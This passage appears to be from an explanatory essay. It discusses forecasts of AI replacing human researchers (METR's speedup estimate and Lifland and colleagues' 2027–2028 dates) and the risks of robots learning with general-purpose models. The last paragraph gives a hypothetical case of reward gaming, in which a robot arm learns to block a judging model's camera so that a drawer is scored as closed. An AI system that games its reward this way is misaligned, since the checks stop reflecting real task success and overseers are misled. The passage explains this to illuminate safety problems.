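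Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues' calculations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for when AI will replace human researchers. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that other forecasters have also shortened their timelines, and that many sceptics remain.

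If the forecast is even roughly right, the "long-term" dangers of superintelligence are not distant. They might even arrive before those of unsafe exploration. The forecast milestone is beating top experts at all white-collar work, such as planning a factory, which requires no physical handling. Machines could reach it while robots are still practising on real hardware to handle cables and cloth or plug in a charger.

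The word "narrow" also fits newer systems less well than it fitted Google's cooling controller. A vision-language-action model brings general knowledge to any task that someone can describe in a sentence, and in FIND a general-purpose model also chose what to practise and judged the results. These robots start with some information about which actions are dangerous, so they need to learn less from mistakes that cause damage.

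They also have more ways to satisfy the wrong goal. If a judging model classified a drawer as closed whenever the camera couldn't see the gap, an arm that blocked the view by chance would earn the reward and learn to do it again. A force limit would keep the arm from hurting anyone while it practised, but it wouldn't correct the judging model's error.
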